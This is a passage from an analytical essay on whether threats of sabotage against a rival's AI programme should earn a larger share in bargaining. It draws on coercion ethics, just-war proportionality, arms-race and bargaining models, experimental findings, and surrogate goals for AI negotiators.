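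Outsiders can usually see what a state threatening sabotage demands, and this helps with both problems. A state that fears a dangerous system should ask for tests, inspections or a halt. If it offers to let the system run in exchange for 17.5 units, either it never believed in the danger or it is selling permission to endanger everyone else.

Such a sale would be wrong even if Trailer were entitled to destroy the system. Kiener discusses a blackmailer who will report someone's crimes to the police unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but threatening to report it to get something unrelated puts improper pressure on the person threatened. Likewise, a right to stop Leader's system doesn't include a right to demand something in return for leaving it alone.

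Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, also denies that a threat is wrong only because the threatened act would be wrong. He points out that a credible bluff is likely to be worse than a deliberately false warning of harm from another source, and wrong in a different way. Trailer would be deceiving Leader if it falsely warned that criminals were about to attack Leader's data centres. If it bluffed that it would attack the data centres itself unless Leader paid, it would also be trying to control Leader.

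### When the motives are mixed

Governments rarely have only one motive, and security can be a sincere reason for demanding a great deal. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin feared that Germany would attack Leningrad through Finland, so he asked for a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, anchorage in Finnish ports and several islands. When Finland refused, the Soviet Union invaded, and Finland eventually gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

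The test of motive gives an unclear result. Stalin had a defensive reason to want the land, and he might well have taken it even if Finland had nothing else to offer. But the danger came from Germany, and the land belonged to the Finns. Stalin reasoned that each extra piece of territory would make Leningrad safer, and that reasoning has no obvious limit. Trailer could likewise argue that it needs a larger share, 42.5 units, to protect itself against a rival with far better AI. Some of that may be true, but Trailer's fear would not by itself entitle it to Leader's resources.

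Sechser's analysis also suggests a way to detect mixed motives. In his model, greater military power leads states to make larger and riskier demands. A demand motivated by self-protection should instead depend on the size of the danger. If Trailer demands more each time its weapons improve, although Leader's programme is no more dangerous than before, Trailer is at least partly seeking concessions in exchange for not attacking.

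Outsiders may still be unable to tell whether sabotage is a threat or self-defence. They would have to judge how dangerous Leader's system was, what Leader intended to do with it and what Trailer would have accepted instead. Each government has reason to mislead them, Leader by calling all resistance extortion and Trailer by calling every demand self-defence. Members of Trailer's government may also have different motives, since its scientists might fear an accident while its generals want territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will dismiss the idea as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. If so, an attack on a dangerous programme might look to most of the world like unprovoked aggression.

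*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, specifies in advance when states may use force against a forbidden project, in order to reduce this uncertainty. According to its notes, spelling out the conditions may help prevent misuse. Trailer would then have to show that its attack met a published standard, instead of asking others to trust its motives. The treaty would protect a state from a rival's project without giving that state a larger share of anyone's resources.

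### Preventive attack and proportionality

Traditional accounts of self-defence allow a state to strike first only in narrow circumstances. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming". In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer set a somewhat looser standard, permitting a first strike against a state that clearly intends to do harm and is actively preparing for it, if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He rejected wars fought only to preserve a balance of power.

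These standards fit an AI programme badly. Leader might never mass troops or announce a hostile plan, and by the time its superiority was obvious, an attack might no longer work. This is a serious argument for acting earlier than Webster would allow. But acting earlier makes mistakes more likely, because Trailer would be attacking on the basis of a forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two Cold War precedents: Bertrand Russell's support for preventive action against the Soviet Union, and American plans in the 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. These show that otherwise cautious people can find prevention attractive, but not that it would have been right. The United States has lived with a nuclear-armed China since 1964.

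Even a justified defence must be proportionate: it should do no more harm than it prevents and use the least harmful means that would work. Sabotage in the example reduces the total from 70 units to 25. If Leader's system has a 60 per cent chance of destroying everything, doing nothing leaves an average of 28 units. By attacking, Trailer would gain one unit on average, but Leader would lose four. If everyone's losses count equally, the attack does more good than harm only when the risk is above about 64 per cent, although Trailer would benefit at anything above 50. Many people would give less weight to losses that Leader brought on itself by endangering others, which would lower the 64 per cent threshold.

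A smaller attack would be easier to justify. If Trailer could stop the dangerous system by an attack that reduced Leader's 60 units to 50 and left its own 10 unchanged, the attack would be worthwhile at any risk above about 14 per cent. It would also be less useful as a bargaining tool. With 50 and 10 as the disagreement point, equal division gives Trailer 30 units, compared with 42.5 if it threatens the full attack. The extra 12.5 units come from destruction that Trailer doesn't need for its defence. A state that prepares the larger attack when the smaller one would work therefore gives others a reason to doubt its motives.

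The smaller attack may not always be available. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, and that if AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes. The draft treaty treats even narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and holds that force should stop once the threat has clearly been removed. On that principle, Trailer would have to stop attacking and demanding payment once Leader had shut the system down.

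Trailer might still have a claim to compensation. If Leader wrongly endangered Trailer, and Trailer lost 5 units stopping the danger, Leader should repay them, just as it should if Trailer had spent them on shelters instead of sabotage.

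## Whether rewarding threats produces more of them

In the running example, Trailer already has the means of sabotage. But a state has to build such weapons, and it has more reason to build them if they will raise its share. If rewarding threats leads both sides to spend heavily on making and resisting them, less will be left to divide.

The table shows the most Trailer would pay for sabotage capacity under several of the approaches already described, assuming it can bind itself to attack.

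| How the parties divide the 100 units | Trailer's share without sabotage capacity | Trailer's share with it | Most Trailer would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division of the surplus, counting threats | 25 | 42.5 | 17.5 |
| Equal split limited by what each could get by leaving | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Equal division from Gauthier's baseline | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Enforceable division closest to a just share of 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
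| Enforceable division closest to a just share of 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Under the first rule, Leader would also spend up to 17.5 units to make its data centres invulnerable. Neither side's spending would add to the 100 units.

The last row is awkward for the view that threats limit only what is enforceable. On that view, Trailer's weapon gives it no claim to anything. But if Trailer is due 60 units and Leader won't let it have more than 40, Trailer gains more from the weapon than it would under the rule that openly rewards threats. Leader could remove this incentive to build the weapon by giving Trailer the 60 units first.

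### A simple arms race

An example based on Skaperdas's *Bargaining versus Fighting* (2006) shows how both sides' spending on arms adds up. Two equal parties contest 100 units, and each can buy arms with other resources. They divide a fraction w of the units in proportion to their spending on arms and split the rest equally. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first gets 100w × a/(a + b) + 50(1 − w) units.

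Each party keeps buying arms until one more unit of spending would raise its share by only one unit. For the first party, this happens when 100w × b/(a + b)² = 1. Because the parties are alike, a equals b, and each spends 25w.

If arms determine the whole division (w = 1), each party spends 25 units on them. Their arms cancel out, so each gets the 50 units it could have had if neither had armed, and together they have wasted 50 units. They waste 25 units in total at w = 0.5 and none at w = 0.

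Skaperdas points out that w can also stand for the probability both parties assign to dividing by strength rather than equally. A norm against rewarding threats can therefore reduce arming even if nobody fully trusts it. If both sides think the norm has an even chance of holding, they spend half as much on arms as they would without it.

This is a problem for anyone who bases justice on agreement between self-interested parties. If equal parties chose a rule before they armed, both would choose one that ignores arms, since each would get 50 units instead of 25. A principle isn't shown to be false because it leaves both parties worse off, but that result does count against a principle that is supposed to rest on mutual advantage.

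The argument is weaker when the parties are unequal. Suppose each unit the stronger party spends on arms is as effective as four units the weaker party spends.

| Weight on arms (w) | Equal parties: net gain of each | Unequal parties: net gain of the stronger | Unequal parties: net gain of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 57 | 27 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At w = 1, the unequal parties waste 32 units, but the stronger one still gets more than it would from an equal split. In this model, a party prefers this rule to an equal split when its arms are more than about 2.4 times as effective as the other side's. If the threat is sabotage, that party might be Trailer, which is behind in AI but has the better threat.

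### Three ways to divide disputed land

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, analysed a fuller model. Two parties dispute a piece of land. Each also has some land of its own and a workforce that can make guns or produce goods. Each additional unit of land raises output by less than the one before. The parties can't make an enforceable agreement to limit guns, so each first chooses how many to make. They then either fight, with the winner taking all the disputed land, or divide it by a rule they both knew in advance.

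The paper compares three rules:

- Splitting the surplus gives both parties the same gain over what they would expect from fighting.
- Equal sacrifice starts from each party's ideal, the most it could get if the other received just enough to settle. Both then fall short of their ideals by the same amount.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the gain it would make at its ideal. With two parties, this matches Gauthier's rule of relative concession.

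If the parties are equal, each gets half the disputed land under any of these rules, but the number of guns they make depends on the rule. Splitting the surplus leads to the most guns and the lowest payoffs. Equal sacrifice leads to the fewest guns and the highest payoffs, with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in between.

When the parties split the surplus, one party's guns reduce the total available to both but strengthen only that party's bargaining position. Guns bring a smaller reward under equal sacrifice. They help a party mainly by lowering the other side's ideal, but making them also lowers the party's own ideal because it leaves fewer workers to produce goods.

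A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the rules differ. Suppose each party values land at the square root of its area, fighting destroys nothing, and extra guns raise one party's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. The table shows that party's new share of the land, alongside its share if value is proportional to area.

| Rule | Share if value is the square root of area | Share if value is proportional to area |
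|---|---|---|
| Splitting the surplus | 64% | 60% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61% | 60% |
| Equal sacrifice | 58% | 60% |

The last column shows that the advantage of equal sacrifice depends on diminishing returns. Leader and Trailer value every unit equally, so equal sacrifice doesn't reduce the reward for sabotage. Their ideals are the same as their claims under Gauthier's rule. Each gives up 15 units of its ideal when bargaining starts from the walk-away point and 37.5 when it starts from the threat point, so the shares are the same as if they split the surplus equally.

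The choice among these rules may therefore matter more for some values than for others. A state that wants security and a comfortable life for its citizens gains less and less from extra resources, but someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible might have linear values, valuing the last galaxy as much as the first. Forethought suggests that linear values could become more common, because very wealthy people may turn to whichever of their desires are hardest to satisfy, and reflection aided by superintelligence may lead more people to adopt such values. Between parties with linear values, the reward for sabotage would remain unless they also changed the baseline, as Gauthier did, or used a rule that is less sensitive to the power to destroy, such as the ROSE value.

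### When one side is much stronger

Anbarci and colleagues proved their ranking only for equal parties. In their numerical calculations for unequal parties, the ranking failed only when the differences were substantial. With large enough differences, there may be no rule that is best for both sides, but even then, neither splitting the surplus nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was ever best for both. Leader would have six times as much as Trailer without an agreement, so the ranking may well fail for them.

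Inequality can also make the stronger side prefer a fight. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) compares two parties that prepare for war with two that prepare to bargain. Both pairs invest in arms at the start, but only the pair that fights suffers the further losses of fighting. The pair that bargains splits the gains from avoiding war equally, using the expected result of war as the disagreement point.

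The table applies their formulas to a prize of 100 units. One side's efforts are three times as effective as the other's, and early investment counts half as much as later effort.

| | Stronger side if they fight | Weaker side if they fight | Stronger side if they bargain | Weaker side if they bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early investment in arms | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Further cost of fighting | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
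| Expected share of the prize | 90 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Net gain | 72.9 | 0.1 | 65.6 | 15.6 |

The weaker side arms about ten times as heavily for bargaining as for war, because arms can get it a larger share even though it would probably lose a war. The stronger side then has to concede more, and it does better by committing itself to fight. A rule that credits the weaker side's threats in order to keep the peace can therefore give the stronger side a reason to refuse to bargain.

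This result depends on high inequality and on the importance of early investment. The model also leaves out destruction of the prize. Leader would find war much less attractive if it expected Trailer's sabotage to reduce its 60 units to 20.

### Trade as a reason not to arm

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that can trade if they stay at peace. Each can turn its resources into guns or into a product the other doesn't make. They gain more from trade when their products are less alike.

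Large gains from trade can remove the reason to arm. If half the resource with trade is worth at least as much to each country as all of it without trade, neither makes guns under equal sacrifice. Each country's ideal outcome is then to share the resource and trade, so it gains nothing from the power to take more. Splitting the surplus can also lead to peace without guns in part of this range, but it can lead to an armed peace under the same conditions. The countries always make some guns under Nash's rule.

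When the gains from trade are smaller, countries arm under all three rules, but least under equal sacrifice. Splitting the surplus leads to the most guns, but it still leaves both countries better off than war, in which each would turn half its resources into guns.

This test, applied roughly to Leader and Trailer, gives a discouraging result. Cooperation raises their total from 70 units to 100, but half of 100 is 50, less than the 70 that one of them could have by taking everything. Advanced AI might further weaken the incentive for peace if it let Leader produce what it now buys from Trailer.

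Garfinkel and Syropoulos also warn that their conclusion, that war is never worthwhile, may not hold when countries face each other repeatedly. Countries that can't make a binding agreement about future divisions may have to arm again before each negotiation, whereas winning a war might remove the rival permanently. A division of the long-term future would avoid the expense of repeatedly arming if both sides could rely on it. If they couldn't, the chance of a permanent victory would make war more tempting.

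### How people bargain in experiments

These models assume that bargainers take full advantage of a better disagreement payoff, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this by having people divide a sum of money. Disagreement payoffs were drawn randomly each round, and both bargainers knew them. When one person's payoff changed, the bargainers responded only about half as much as theory predicts.

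The effect was similar whether people stated their demands simultaneously or bargained more freely. It persisted in later rounds and when the experimenters moderately changed the stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that people's concern for what others receive could explain it, but risk aversion couldn't.

If Leader and Trailer behaved like the people in the experiment, sabotage capacity would bring Trailer about 8.75 extra units instead of 17.5. In the simple arms race, halving the weight on arms would halve each side's spending. But those people had not chosen their disagreement payoffs or threatened anyone to improve them. People might concede less to a deliberate threat because they resent it, or more because they fear it. A government dividing the future may also care less about its rival's share than a laboratory volunteer cares about a stranger's.

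Other experiments have examined how inequality affects the frequency of conflict. Schaller and Skaperdas report three of them:

- Sieberg and colleagues had people make alternating offers, with fixed chances of winning if they failed to agree. Conflict was more common than theory predicted, but greater inequality didn't make it more common still.
- Kimbrough and colleagues let people settle disputes by a random device instead of bargaining. Inequality increased conflict, but less than theory predicted.
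- Herbst and colleagues found that inequality increased conflict when people had to bargain over the division, but not when the experimenters had set the division in advance.

Schaller and Skaperdas note that Herbst and colleagues attributed the difference to uncertainty about what the other side would demand. This suggests that a clear rule can prevent some conflict, but not that the rule should ignore power, because the divisions set in advance reflected the parties' unequal strength. The models' central prediction is that people arm less when arms bring a smaller reward, and the three experiments don't show whether they do.

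### What the record of threats can show

Historical data are also limited because they include only the threats that governments made. If a state is so well known for refusing to give in that nobody threatens it, its success does not appear in the data. A high failure rate among recorded threats might even come from a few reckless governments that ignored other states' reputations for refusing.

Sechser reports that states with an advantage in nuclear weapons tend to fail more often when they make coercive threats. He takes this to support his theory that powerful states risk making larger demands. He also cites a database of 210 coercive episodes between 1918 and 2001 and reports that threats succeed less often when the target is militarily stronger, which seems to conflict with the first finding. Neither finding shows whether giving in to one threat leads to others.

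His model explains why it might. Suppose Leader holds a resource worth 100 units and Trailer demands part of it. In a war, Trailer would have a 20 per cent chance of taking all of it. Leader would also lose 25 units from fighting if it is vulnerable and 5 if it is tough, but Trailer doesn't know which it is. If Trailer could make only one demand, a vulnerable Leader would give up as much as 45 units to avoid war.

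Now suppose Trailer may make a second demand over an equally valuable resource, and Leader counts that dispute half as much as the present one. If Leader gives in to the first demand, it reveals its vulnerability and can expect a second demand for 45 units. If it fights, Trailer will think it is tough and ask for only 25. The 20-unit difference, at half weight, is worth 10 units now, so a vulnerable Leader will give up no more than 35 units the first time.

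In this model, Leader is harder to coerce when it expects further demands, but that expectation can also cause a war over terms Leader would otherwise have accepted. Sechser concludes that a coercer can improve its chances by credibly promising not to make more demands. Such a promise will be hard to believe if Trailer's system of sabotage remains in place after Leader has conceded.

### The cost of refusing

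If Leader always refused to give in to threats, nobody could gain by threatening it, but some threateners might not believe it would refuse, and others might already be committed to attacking. Finland refused Stalin's demands in 1939, which led to a war that killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, but Finland still lost the territory he wanted.

Leader would face a similar gamble. If it gives in to the threat, it keeps 57.5 units. If it adopts a policy of refusing, it gets 75 units when the policy prevents the threat and 20 when Trailer attacks. The policy is better for Leader only if it prevents the threat more than about 68 per cent of the time.

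Refusing threats is better for everyone affected, taken together, only if it prevents more waste than it causes. Suppose that paying threats would lead the two sides to spend 15 units on attack and defence, leaving 85 of the 100. Refusal preserves all 100 units when it works but only 25 when it fails, so on average it preserves more than paying only if it works more than 80 per cent of the time. The more destructive the threatened attack, the more reliable refusal has to be, although such a threat would also be the most dangerous to reward.

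Forethought is particularly concerned about threats to create things that the target considers terrible. In its example, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals because Bob cares about them, although she gains nothing from mistreating them. Carrying out a threat like this can make the future worse than nothing by Bob's standards, whereas sabotage can at worst leave nothing of value.

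Forethought argues that even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value, on views that weigh bad things much more heavily than good ones. Suppose that of every 100 units of resources, 99 produce good things and 1 goes to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on good things adds 1 to the total and each unit spent on threats subtracts 100, the total is −1. If good and bad things weighed the same, the total would be 98.

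The danger is similar on views where extra good things eventually stop adding value but extra bad things always make matters worse. It might also arise if bad things took far fewer resources to produce than good things. If carrying out threats used a large fraction of resources, most value could be lost even on a view that gives bad things no special weight.

Successful threats can also do lasting harm, because people with better moral views may be less willing to threaten others and so could lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought isn't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. It says it hasn't examined the subject closely and that researchers hesitate to publish on it because learning about threats may encourage people to make them. Forethought recommends trying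 hard to prevent such threats, even at some sacrifice, and it therefore bases this more on how much could be lost than on an estimate of how likely the loss is.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Even if nobody can reliably prevent threats, it may be possible to reduce the damage when negotiations fail. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes giving an AI system an additional goal to attract threats that would otherwise target what its owner cares about. The system would try to avoid some harmless event as strongly as it would try to avoid the real harm.

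For example, Leader could put an AI system in charge of its negotiations and have the system treat the destruction of an empty building as a loss of 40 units. Trailer could then threaten the building and get the same concession as it would by threatening the data centres. If the talks failed, Trailer would destroy the building, and Leader would still have its 60 units.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a more general idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They consider people who let representatives act for them, and ask how those people could change the representatives' instructions so that nobody ends up worse off, however the representatives would have acted under the original instructions.

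Suppose Leader and Trailer both tell their systems to bargain as they would if failure led to sabotage. The two governments also arrange that, if the talks fail, Trailer will destroy only the empty building, without any loss to itself. If the talks have a 10 per cent chance of failing and otherwise produce the division from the threat point, the expected results are as follows.

| What happens if the talks fail | Leader's expected units | Trailer's expected units | Expected total |
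|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer sabotages the data centres | 53.75 | 38.75 | 92.5 |
| Trailer destroys the empty building | 57.75 | 39.25 | 97 |

Both sides gain from the change, whatever the chance of failure. They don't have to agree on whether threats should count towards a just share, because the change doesn't affect the negotiated division.

The difficulty is making sure that the systems bargain as before. If Leader's system conceded less to save the building than to save the data centres, Trailer would go back to threatening the data centres. If it conceded more, Leader would have made itself easier to exploit. Trailer would also need to be able to check how Leader's system would respond, which may be beyond current methods for inspecting AI systems.

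Even with a perfect substitute, Trailer would still gain 17.5 units by acquiring sabotage capacity. The substitute might also make Trailer's government more willing to issue threats, since it would no longer lose 5 units by carrying one out. The guarantee that nobody ends up worse off holds only if the governments make threats no more often than before. Leader's government would also have to persuade its citizens to give up 17.5 real units to save an empty building.
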